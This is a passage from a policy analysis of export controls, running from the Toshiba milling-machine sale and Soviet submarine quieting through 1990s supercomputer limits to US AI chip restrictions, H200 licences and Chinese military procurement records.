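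Norwegian and American accounts also differed on how suddenly Soviet submarines became quieter. Wicken reports a view from Norway's defence research institute that many small improvements had halved the submarines' noise every three years. Some American politicians said that the milling machines alone had cut it to a twentieth. At the Norwegian rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years, so the politicians were crediting eight machines with more than a decade of ordinary progress. Their evidence was a story about a noisy submarine that the Americans had followed to its home port, which was much quieter when it next went to sea. The shipyard may have fitted a new propeller, but it could also have put the engines on softer mountings during the same visit.

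The Norwegian figure is also open to some doubt. It came from a government institute when the Norwegian state owned one of the guilty companies, and American experience did not fit such a smooth decline. American naval engineers had forecast quiet Soviet submarines for about twenty years. As late as 1976 they were surprised by how loud a new class still was, and one of them admitted that the failed forecast had damaged their credibility. The threat became real two years later with the Victor III, but the Navy's specialists at first thought it was louder than it was.

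### What a better propeller was worth

A submarine's noise comes from its machinery, its propeller and the water flowing past its hull. Wicken concludes that machinery produced most of the detectable noise on nuclear submarines. A better propeller does little to quiet a submarine with loud pumps.

That conclusion points to a smaller effect than Washington claimed, but the best argument for a larger one also starts from the fact that the Soviet Union had been quieting its submarines' machinery. Once the pumps and generators were quiet, the low beat of the propeller blades was among the main sounds sonar could still detect. In 1984 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, testified that the Navy needed better low-frequency sensors to detect the propeller noise of quiet submarines. The milling machines may have arrived just as propeller noise began to matter most.

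Even then, the Soviet Union didn't strictly need the machines to make quiet propellers. An American specialist in submarine warfare pointed out that a quiet propeller had to be designed before any machine could cut it, and called the design the real breakthrough. American and Norwegian experts seem to have agreed that Soviet craftsmen could finish a quiet propeller by hand. American yards still did part of this work by hand. But hand-finishing was slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines. Wicken reports that Norwegian officials thought the machines mattered mainly because they let the Soviet Union make good propellers in quantity.

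This is probably the most defensible account of the effect, which is serious because a navy with 300 quiet submarines is much more dangerous than one with 20. But this account concerns how soon the whole fleet would be quiet, while most of the public argument was about whether the Soviet Union could make a quiet submarine at all.

### The price of the damage

A Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor that, according to a secret American assessment, the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years to make up for it. King's College London reports other estimates of the damage, ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. In the rule p × L × r > C, if the loss (L) varies a hundredfold, so does the minimum probability (p) that would justify a restriction, so estimates this far apart could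 support almost any policy.

The $25–30 billion was also the cost of responding to quiet submarines, whatever had made them quiet, and the United States had already been paying it. Wicken notes that it spent or budgeted $15 billion on new ways of detecting submarines between 1983 and 1987, and nobody in Washington knew about the sale for the first few of those years. To find the damage the machines did, an analyst would have to subtract what the Navy would have spent without them, which none of the public estimates do.

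Officials also disagreed about whom to blame. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, mainly blamed the milling machines. John Lehman, the Navy secretary, blamed John Walker, a Navy warrant officer who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years. The two explanations are compatible. In Wrubel's account, the Soviet Union sought the machines because the Walker ring had told it how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Both men attributed the loss to treachery, but Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the Navy, told Congress that the Soviet advances were "by and large not stolen or bought from the United States", though he thought foreign technology had helped in acoustics and manufacturing. Polmar said more bluntly that Washington was looking for any excuse other than Soviet effort.

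The sceptics had interests too. Toshiba was fighting to keep its US market, where it sold $2.3 billion of goods a year. Its lawyers reported that its workers had seen similar French milling machines in the Soviet Union in 1983.

If that report was right and the French machines could do the same work, blocking the Toshiba sale would have achieved less. American officials replied that the French machines were evidently not good enough, since the submarines had stayed noisy, but this assumes that the propellers were causing the noise. The Soviet Union was willing to pay $17 million and run an elaborate deception to get the Japanese machines, which suggests that it saw an advantage in them. That is fair evidence that the machines had some effect, though the Soviet Union could have been mistaken about what it needed.

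The public record does not settle which machines cut submarine propellers, how much of the later quieting came from propellers, or how long hand-finishing would have delayed the quieting. The answers probably lie in Soviet shipyard records and American sonar recordings. The evidence indicates that the sale was illegal and useful to the Soviet navy, but that it did not start the quieting.

### What the embargo as a whole achieved

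The effects of forty years of refused sales are even harder to assess than those of one sale. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

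*Hard Then, Harder Now*, which reports both judgements, also gives a later Pentagon estimate that is hard to reconcile with Mountain's. The Pentagon used documents from a KGB defector to estimate that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If the lead shrank steadily, it would have been around nine years in 1978. Mountain may have meant only the part of the lead that the controls had produced; otherwise, one of the estimates was badly wrong. Both also came from a department arguing for strict controls. Mountain's estimate supported the claim that the controls worked, and the later one supported the claim that they needed tightening.

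In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union had. The percentage is a share of the Western technology only, though it is easy to misread as a share of all Soviet military technology. It shows that the Soviet Union got around the embargo mainly by spying, perhaps because the embargo had closed the easier routes. It doesn't measure how much the stolen goods improved any weapon.

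*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not absorb the Western technology it obtained. Its engineers copied Western factories, but by the time they had finished, the West had moved on. Managers had little reason to risk a new process. At one chemical plant, they made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise. If this is right, CoCom's defenders have been crediting the embargo with a gap that the Soviet economy would have produced anyway.

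The argument is persuasive for civilian industry but weaker for weapons. According to the study itself, the Soviet military had the best engineers and priority access to equipment, and was reasonably good at innovation. The Pentagon's figures, if reliable, also suggest that the country was absorbing technology rather well, since cutting a lead by six years in a decade meant making sixteen years of progress in ten.

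The authors expect controls to work less well against China than CoCom's did against the Soviet Union, because Chinese companies, unlike Soviet ones, learn from the technology they obtain and improve on it. They will find substitutes faster, which makes controls less effective. But a rival that can make good use of chips also gains more from each one it gets, so a restriction that does keep chips from it is worth more. The Soviet experience can't show which effect matters more, because the Soviet Union was bad at both finding substitutes and using the technology it obtained.

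### Setting a limit for supercomputers

Computers are the closest precedent, and CoCom seems to have done better with them. Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of nearly every computer to Communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a powerful Western computer during the Cold War. Supercomputers of that period cost tens of millions of dollars and few were sold, whereas microchips, which Soviet agents stole in quantity, were small and plentiful.

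Personal computers ended the general ban. Companies around the world made millions of them, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models. It kept controls on the most powerful machines and coordinated them with Japan, the only other country making such machines. These controls required a definition of a supercomputer. From 1991 the threshold was 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. By 1994 the threshold had risen to 1,500 because of progress in the industry, and ordinary office workstations had begun to exceed the old one.

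Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a method. They set out three premises that any such control needs. First, some important military problems can't be solved, or can be solved only badly, without a powerful computer. Second, some hostile country has the scientists and armed forces to work on those problems. Third, the computers have features that make them possible to control. The first premise corresponds roughly to effect, the second to use, and the third to access and denial. The control has no purpose if either of the first two premises fails, and it can't work if the third fails.

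The premises set a lower and an upper bound on a sensible limit. The lower bound is the computing power that a determined country can get whatever the United States does. Goodman and colleagues estimated it from the size, price and sales of the machines on the market, how easily an owner could upgrade them, and how many dealers sold them. The upper bound is the power needed for the least demanding important military task above that level. If there is no gap between the two bounds, there is no sensible limit.

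In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 Mtops. They found one cluster of military research tasks that began at about 7,000, and a cluster of operational tasks that began at about 10,000, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. So there was a gap, but they expected it to close quickly:

| Date | Power nobody can control (Mtops) | Can a limit protect research tasks at 7,000? | Can a limit protect operational tasks at 10,000? |
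|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | about 7,500 | No | Yes |
| Before 2000 | above 16,000 | No | No |

Weather forecasting shows how the method works on a single task. An army that can predict fog or high winds over a battlefield two days ahead has an advantage over one that can't. Goodman and colleagues placed forecasts precise enough for military operations in the group at 10,000 Mtops. In 1995 a hostile country could count on at most half of that, so a limit of 7,000, for example, would keep the task out of its reach. If the uncontrollable level grew at a steady rate from 7,500 at the start of 1997 to 16,000 at the end of 1999, it would pass 10,000 early in 1998, and the limit would have kept such forecasts out of reach for about two and a half years.

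The value of those years depends on what a country could do with half the computing power. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates each one repeatedly. Halving the width of the cells gives four times as many of them and usually requires time steps half as long, so it takes about eight times the computing. By the same arithmetic, halving the computing power makes the cells only about 26% wider. A forecaster who wanted 10-kilometre cells would have to accept 12.6-kilometre ones or wait twice as long. The wider cells give a worse forecast, but hardly the "severely degraded" solution that the first premise requires. Performance can decline gradually below the stated minimum computing power for a task, and the same may be true of military AI.

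### Clusters of ordinary machines

The limit applied to each computer separately. By the mid-1990s engineers could link many ordinary workstations and divide a problem among them. Twenty workstations rated at 500 Mtops each would have a nominal total of 10,000 Mtops, though each one was far below the limit and legal to export. Buyers could also start with a modest machine and add processors later without the seller's knowledge.

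A cluster seldom delivers its nominal power, because the machines have to wait for one another. Trying millions of keys to break a code is easy to divide, since each machine can work independently. Weather modelling is harder to divide, because each cell depends on its neighbours and the machines must exchange results at every step. The Mtops measure did not account for this traffic between computers. Some military tasks depended more on communications than on raw speed, and Goodman and colleagues wrote that the government "should not delude itself that this policy is retarding such applications".

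The 1995 study covered clusters only briefly and recommended a separate study of them. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later defined a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers. AI data centres are also clusters, so a limit on each chip isn't enough, and the November 2026 rule on remote access therefore adds up the power of the whole installation.

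In 1998 Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They judged that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military tasks used powerful computers, but it had become difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that would suffer severely without a machine the United States could withhold.

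### Loosening without evidence

The government did not wait for that second study. In January 1996 it let American companies sell computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a licence. Sales to military buyers there still required a licence from 2,000 Mtops upwards. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Unlicensed machines then reached China and Russia, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

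GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the decision to relax computer export controls rested on weak evidence. Goodman and colleagues had called computers below 4,000–5,000 Mtops uncontrollable without showing it. For instance, they said a model becomes hard to track once its makers have sold between 200 and several thousand, which is too vague to test. They argued that control would cost too much but did not estimate the cost. They described only American military uses of computers, although the government had asked what other countries could do with them. Goodman replied that the government did not collect the data needed to answer that question.

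GAO criticized the officials who used the study more strongly. They had not analysed the threat from selling the computers, and a former Pentagon official said nobody had asked the department to do so. They also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 Mtops for military buyers when their own experts thought computers below 4,000 could not be controlled. Here the failure of evidence led to too little alarm. An administration that wanted to help exporters accepted a convenient claim about what could be controlled, as readily as others had accepted convenient claims about Soviet submarines.

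The auditors' evidence was only a partial rebuttal. They found that foreign companies were not freely selling computers above 2,000 Mtops to countries like China. But Goodman and colleagues had worried mostly about American machines leaking through dealers and second-hand sales, which a survey of foreign manufacturers would not detect. Government agencies also gave GAO no evidence that anyone had illegally upgraded an exported computer. This was weak reassurance, because the agencies' inspections could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating, and China did not allow inspections at all. Location tracking for AI chips, which Congress was considering in December 2026, would also fail to show what the chips were calculating.

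In June 1998, two and a half years after the rules changed, the Department of Energy produced a proper assessment of one threat, that other countries could use such computers to design nuclear weapons. It found that the computers' usefulness depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether a country had good nuclear test data to check its simulations against. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned further testing. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so much. India and Pakistan could probably make better use of machines of 1,000–4,000 Mtops than they could have a few months earlier, because both had tested weapons that May. A country building its first, simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

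## Official reasons for restricting AI chips and the legal tests they face

American officials loosened export controls on computers in 1996 without anyone asking the Pentagon to analyse the threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security did publish its reasons for restricting AI chips, so readers can compare each claim with the evidence offered for it.

### The military uses named in 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was already using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also listed autonomous military systems, including ones for radar, jamming and intercepting signals. It said China was using advanced computers to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles, analyse battlefield effects, and watch its own citizens.

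The Bureau supported these claims partly with its own earlier decisions. Of the 28 organisations affected by the rule, it had put four on the Entity List in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used in nuclear weapons work, five in 2019 over very fast supercomputers and military ties, and seven in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons programmes. For the other twelve, it gave only a general reference to national security. The Bureau also quoted the 2021 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The quoted passages give good reason to worry about Chinese nuclear weapons but don't mention chips.

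The earlier listings are some evidence of military use, mainly in supercomputers that simulate weapons. The Bureau cited no document or incident as evidence of AI use in command decisions or jamming. It wrote that there was a "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips ending up in military programmes, but gave no example. It did not estimate how much the chips would improve the PLA's performance on any task, or how long a restriction would delay it. Officials may have had secret evidence on all of this that they would not normally publish in a regulation, but readers in 2022 had to take most of the military case on trust.

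### What the Bureau added in 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) listed more uses, including cyber attacks, uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons. Its claim was also more cautious, which made it easier to defend and harder to disprove. In 2022 the Bureau had written that China was using these computers for military purposes, but now it wrote that the most advanced AI models had the "most significant potential" for such uses.

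The new evidence mostly concerned access to chips. The Bureau cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, but it didn't name the reports. For military use, it cited the 2023 threat assessment, which said that China's AI and data analysis "could expand beyond domestic use". That sentence seems to be about AI that China was using at home.

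The Bureau also answered 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter cited research finding that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which American controls would hardly affect. The Bureau conceded that this might be true of "certain" weapons but said, without giving a source, that advanced chips were "critical" to hypersonic missiles and to the supercomputers that help design weapons. The published comments and answers did not discuss the controls' effect any more directly than this.

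The Bureau also did not connect its performance limits to a military task, which Goodman and colleagues had tried to do for supercomputers in 1995. It set the main limit at 4,800 units of total processing performance without naming anything an army could do with a chip rated at 4,800 that it couldn't do with one rated at 4,000. There may be no such task. Since training a large model takes thousands of chips, a limit on each one mostly makes the work slower and more expensive. The military justification would then depend on how much the delay and expense matter, which the Bureau did not explain.

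### Keeping as large a lead as possible

Officials had also been giving a different reason since before the first rule. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the Bureau acted, national security adviser Jake Sullivan named computing as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that it should keep "as large a lead as possible".

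A commenter quoted that phrase to the Bureau, which replied that its controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy. Military use and the lead were therefore both official reasons from the start, the first stated in the regulation and the second in Sullivan's speech, rather than one replacing the other.

The two reasons need different evidence. If the aim is to stop the PLA from using chips for a particular purpose, officials have to show that it uses them that way or soon will. If the aim is the largest possible lead, any sale that helps a Chinese AI company counts against it, whether or not the PLA uses the chips. Officials then have to show that a lead in compute produces a military advantage, and that the controls widen the lead more than they narrow it by encouraging China to build its own chips. The Bureau acknowledged in 2023 that its rules might give Chinese suppliers an opening,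 and asked the public for information about what those suppliers could make.

Politicians have since relied heavily on the lead as a justification. When the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quoted the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a much stronger claim in a committee statement supporting a chip security bill. He said that these chips "drive everything taking place" in the wars in Iran, Russia and Ukraine, but armies there also depend on artillery, mines and trenches. Under Kaufmann's first test, a claim is threat inflation if disinterested experts would not find it plausible. Mast's claim meets that test, whatever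 the chips' true military value.

### Selling chips for money or concessions

In 2023 the Bureau insisted that the controls were not trade measures, but the second Trump administration made them part of trade policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 restriction in July 2025 as a negotiating chip in talks with China, and the following month the administration approved H20 sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. President Donald Trump announced on social media that the administration wanted 25% for the H200, ArcaMax reports.

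In January 2026 Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. ArcaMax reports that he endorsed a post arguing that the bill would weaken Trump's ability to position the United States against China.

Each of the reasons given since 2022 could justify a policy if the evidence were there:

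| Reason | Evidence it would need | What officials have published |
|---|---|---|
| Stop particular military uses | The PLA uses the chips, or models trained on them, and performs better as a result | Lists of uses, earlier Entity List decisions and quotations from threat assessments |
| Keep the largest possible lead | More compute gives a military advantage, and controls widen the lead by more than they help Chinese chipmakers | Statements that the lead matters and that controls have extended it |
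| Sell for a share of the proceeds | The gain from sales exceeds the expected military loss | The percentages, without an estimate of the loss |
| Trade access for concessions | China gave up something worth more than the expected loss | Remarks that chips were part of trade talks |

The government's share of the proceeds adds less to the case for selling than it seems to, because the cost of a restriction, C in the rule p × L × r > C, already includes lost sales. If Nvidia pays a quarter of its proceeds to the Treasury, that moves money within the United States without making the country richer. Only the part that Nvidia passes on to Chinese buyers through higher prices is a new gain.

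Using the restrictions as leverage in negotiations is more defensible. Governments trade away things of real military value, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. So offering to sell the chips doesn't prove that officials invented the threat. But bargaining gives officials a motive to exaggerate it, because a concession looks more valuable if the chips look dangerous.

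### The H20 and H200 as a test of consistency

Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that the government had restricted the H20 because of the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more memory and moves data faster. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the Bureau's measure of processing power, and the H20 about 2,400. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell without a licence in April, a chip more than six times as powerful can hardly have been safe to sell in December.

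Other parts of the government still thought the H200 was dangerous. On 8 December 2025, the day of Trump's announcement, federal prosecutors in Texas publicised a case about smuggling H100s and H200s to China and described the chips as integral to modern military applications.

The decisions can be reconciled. Nvidia had started selling its stronger Blackwell chips, so the United States could sell the H200 and stay ahead. This is the older policy of keeping a lead of a couple of generations, which Sullivan had rejected. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also argued in July 2025 that selling China lesser chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The H200 also came with conditions on volume, testing and customers that the H20 deal lacked.

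These are respectable arguments, but each implies a claim about the threat that officials should have been willing to state. If staying a generation ahead is enough, the earlier policy of keeping the largest possible lead was too strict. If the conditions make the H200 safe, the Bureau should be able to show that they keep the chips from the PLA. Paying the Treasury 15% or 25% doesn't stop a chip from running in a military supercomputer. It is unclear from the record whether officials overstated the danger in April or understated it in December, but they can't have described it accurately both times unless the facts changed in a way they never published.

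### What the licensing records show

The public learned how many chips the administration had approved when Mast released the Bureau's licensing records on 19 November 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Bureau had approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact total as 879,868, across 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026. A figure of 579,868 that circulated in early December covers only Nvidia's H200s and leaves out 300,000 AMD chips.

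The committee's press release named two buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, Alibaba and Tencent. The records include two more, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the approved sales at 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

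Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30% of the AI chips sent to China had gone to such companies. The four companies account for 31% of the chips approved, not of chips shipped, and J News Network reports that the records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". The percentage may also be too high because, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes, some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after the Bureau had cleared their licences. But Tencent, whose share alone is 17%, had been on the list since January 2025.

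Few of the chips seem to have arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). AsiaOne says that several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each. One obstacle was China's own import rules. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that China allowed imports case by case and that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. These restrictions are a problem for Lutnick's argument, because a government that restricts imports of American chips is trying to avoid depending on them.

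The administration defends the approvals as selective. The Bureau approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell. The Commerce Department told Reuters that applicants had to meet "significant additional national security-related requirements" before it would consider them, and Nvidia pointed to strict conditions and limited volumes. Critics doubt that anyone enforces the conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found empty offices at the addresses of two approved buyers. The companies' executives had links to other firms that the United States had sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. Liza Tobin, a former White House official, said that neither the department nor Nvidia seemed to be doing the necessary checks.

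The empty offices are better evidence against the approvals than the Pentagon's list is, because a buyer that nobody can find at its own address can't credibly promise to screen its customers. Alibaba and Tencent are on the list, but they are huge companies with obvious civilian uses for chips, and being listed does not legally bar a company from buying chips.

### How much evidence the law requires

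The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a test that is sensible as written. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, senior Democrats who oversee export controls, have invoked it against the H200 licences. Under the Act, as quoted by the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, American policy is to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". This test is close to effect, the third of the four links. The Act also requires officials to fully consider the impact on the American economy before they impose a control.

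But almost nobody can enforce these principles in court. The same law exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules of administrative procedure, which require agencies to invite comments before they act and let judges strike down decisions that lack evidence. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. Changji Esquel, a textile company that the Bureau had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, made the second argument, but a federal appeals court rejected it in 2022. The judges considered whether the law clearly forbade such a listing and did not decide whether the allegation was true.

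To add an organisation to the Entity List, the Bureau's regulations require "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable cause to believe it is involved, or is at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests. American courts use the same phrase for the evidence police need to stop and question someone, a lower standard than for an arrest. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so mistaken listings are likely to last longer than mistaken omissions.

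The Bureau needs even less evidence for a country-wide rule than for an Entity List decision. The October 2022 controls apply to every buyer in China, so it did not have to establish any facts about individual buyers. It cited earlier Entity List decisions about sixteen organisations as evidence for the broader rule, although those decisions had required only reasonable suspicion. The suspicions may have been correct, but citing them again added no evidence that they were.

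### Three companies that sued the Pentagon

A company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, by contrast, can ask a judge to review the evidence. The Pentagon needs "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. That is less than proof that the conclusion is more likely true than false, but the Pentagon still has to show its reasons to someone outside the executive branch.

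In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a maker of phones and household electronics, under a 1998 law. The listing would have stopped Americans from investing in the company. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G and on a state award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received for "builders of socialism with Chinese characteristics". In March Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the listing, noting that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004. Neither the investments nor the award showed that the Chinese state or military controlled Xiaomi. The Pentagon dropped the case in May.

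The Pentagon did better in court in 2025. In July Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars and robots. In September he also upheld the listing of DJI, the world's largest maker of small drones, but rejected several of the Pentagon's grounds, including its claim that the Chinese Communist Party indirectly owned or controlled the company. The listing stood because DJI received state support as an officially recognised technology centre and because its drones had substantial military uses, as the war in Ukraine had shown. DJI's own ban on military use did not change the outcome. Both companies appealed.

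The Pentagon's evidence against Hesai and DJI was somewhat better than its evidence against Xiaomi, but the legal test was also easier to meet. Under the 1998 law used for Xiaomi, the Pentagon had to show that the Chinese military or state owned or controlled the company, or was affiliated with it in a similarly close way. It listed Hesai and DJI under a newer law, which covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. Under that law, state support and a product with military uses can be enough. Many Chinese technology companies would probably meet that test, so being on the list is weak evidence about any one of them.

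The rulings have little direct bearing on chips. The judges had to decide whether companies fitted a legal definition, not whether a phone, a sensor or a drone helped the PLA fight better. But the cases show that a judge can separate good grounds from bad ones even on a matter of national security. In DJI's case, the court upheld the Pentagon's listing of the company but rejected several of the Pentagon's claims. No court has examined the military claims in the chip rules in this way.

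### Secrecy and speed

Officials have reasonable grounds for wanting a low standard of proof. Evidence about the PLA often comes from spies or intercepted messages, and publishing it could expose those sources. Delay also weakens the restrictions. The Bureau argued, surely correctly, that Chinese buyers would have used six months' notice of the 2022 rule to stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. The low standard also fits the rule for deciding under uncertainty if the possible loss is very large.

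But these arguments justify acting on weak evidence, not treating it as strong. The need for speed is a reason to act before consulting the public, but it no longer applies once the rule is in place. By December 2026 the chip controls were more than four years old, and the Bureau had had ample time to publish a fuller military case for them.

Secrecy lasts longer, and it lets officials and politicians on every side make claims that nobody else can check. After a classified briefing in April 2026, the heads of two House committees announced that export controls had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race", according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). This is a claim about the effect of denying chips, and the public received only the conclusion. A month earlier, Meeks and Warren had read the first H200 licence and warned that it endangered national security. Bloomberg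 Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026) reports that disclosure restrictions kept them from giving details. Both statements may be accurate, but the secret dissents on Iraq's weapons are a reason not to take such conclusions on trust.

Public comments on the chip rules corrected a technical flaw but did little to test the Bureau's claims about weapons. Engineers complained that the Bureau had measured chips in "operations" without defining an operation, and the Bureau agreed and rewrote the measure. The commenter who questioned whether Chinese weapons needed advanced chips got a two-sentence reply. Nobody outside the government could check the Bureau's claims about hypersonic missiles the way engineers could check its arithmetic.

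Judges and GAO auditors can test secret claims without publishing them, because judges can read classified evidence in private and the auditors can hold security clearances. Officials could also publish the main military judgements with dissents and confidence levels, as the government has done with some National Intelligence Estimates. Licensing data is normally confidential by law, but it was released when a committee chairman wanted it public. It showed that the Bureau had approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list, but not how many chips had reached them.

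## Procurement records as evidence of Chinese military chip use

The licensing records Mast released cover chips that the Bureau let American companies sell. Chinese procurement notices show what buyers wanted, whether or not anyone could legally sell it to them. The PLA publishes thousands of these notices a year to attract bids, and they are the best public evidence on whether it uses American chips.

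A military purchase has four stages: tender, award, delivery and use. The tender describes what a unit wants, and the award names the winning supplier and usually the price. The unit publishes both, but delivery and use seldom leave public documents. A tender therefore proves demand, but proving access and use, the first two of the four links, requires evidence from the last two stages.

### CSET's three studies

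The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied these records before the chip controls existed. Its 2022 report, *Silicon Twist*, examined 66,000 purchase records from 2020 from PLA units and state-owned defence companies. It identified 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed. The researchers found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed in China.

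The sales were probably legal. CSET judged that none of the 97 chips would have needed an export licence at the time, and none of the seven suppliers was on an American list of restricted buyers. The study is therefore evidence of what the PLA bought when it could choose freely. That evidence is incomplete, however. eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China says report* notes that secret purchases might show a different balance between American and Chinese chips.

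CSET's much broader study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, February 2026), analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The authors used keyword searches and a language model to find these requests in a larger collection, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves. The PLA asked for systems to detect ships and submarines, make deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so the authors think the PLA was mainly experimenting.

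The figure of 9,000 includes requests for virtual reality platforms and data collection systems, so it is not a count of AI weapons. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. They did not count requests by task because many were vague or covered several tasks, and they could not tell whether the requests had led to working systems.

The study has weaker evidence on chips than its conclusions suggest. Probasco and colleagues largely left requests for semiconductors to later papers. They found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia and AMD chips, but gave no number. They nonetheless concluded that relaxing the chip controls would make it easier for the PLA to build the systems on its list.

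On 20 April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick supplied part of the missing evidence by reporting "hundreds" of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including the tender for sixteen H100s. In July 2025, another buyer wanted a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", a vague term that could cover many uses. In July 2024, a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide V100 or A100 chips. A supplier could have met that condition with the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

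McFaul and Bresnick say that the procurement documents they reviewed don't let them assess how much the PLA uses American chips, and that many of the documents require domestic technology. But they put their evidence under the heading "The PLA is acquiring advanced U.S. chips", although they had found only that the PLA was asking for them.

CSET's researchers also promised to publish a fuller study of the PLA's requests for compute within months. It was not among the newest reports on CSET's publications page in early October 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared by the start of December. Until it does, nobody outside CSET can tell whether "hundreds" of requests means 200 or 900, or how many led to an award.

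### WireScreen's 3,800 records

The most detailed public count of chip requests comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific AI chip. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. John Costello, a former White House cyber official who wrote the report, prepared detailed case studies of 20 procurements and traced 374 companies involved in them.

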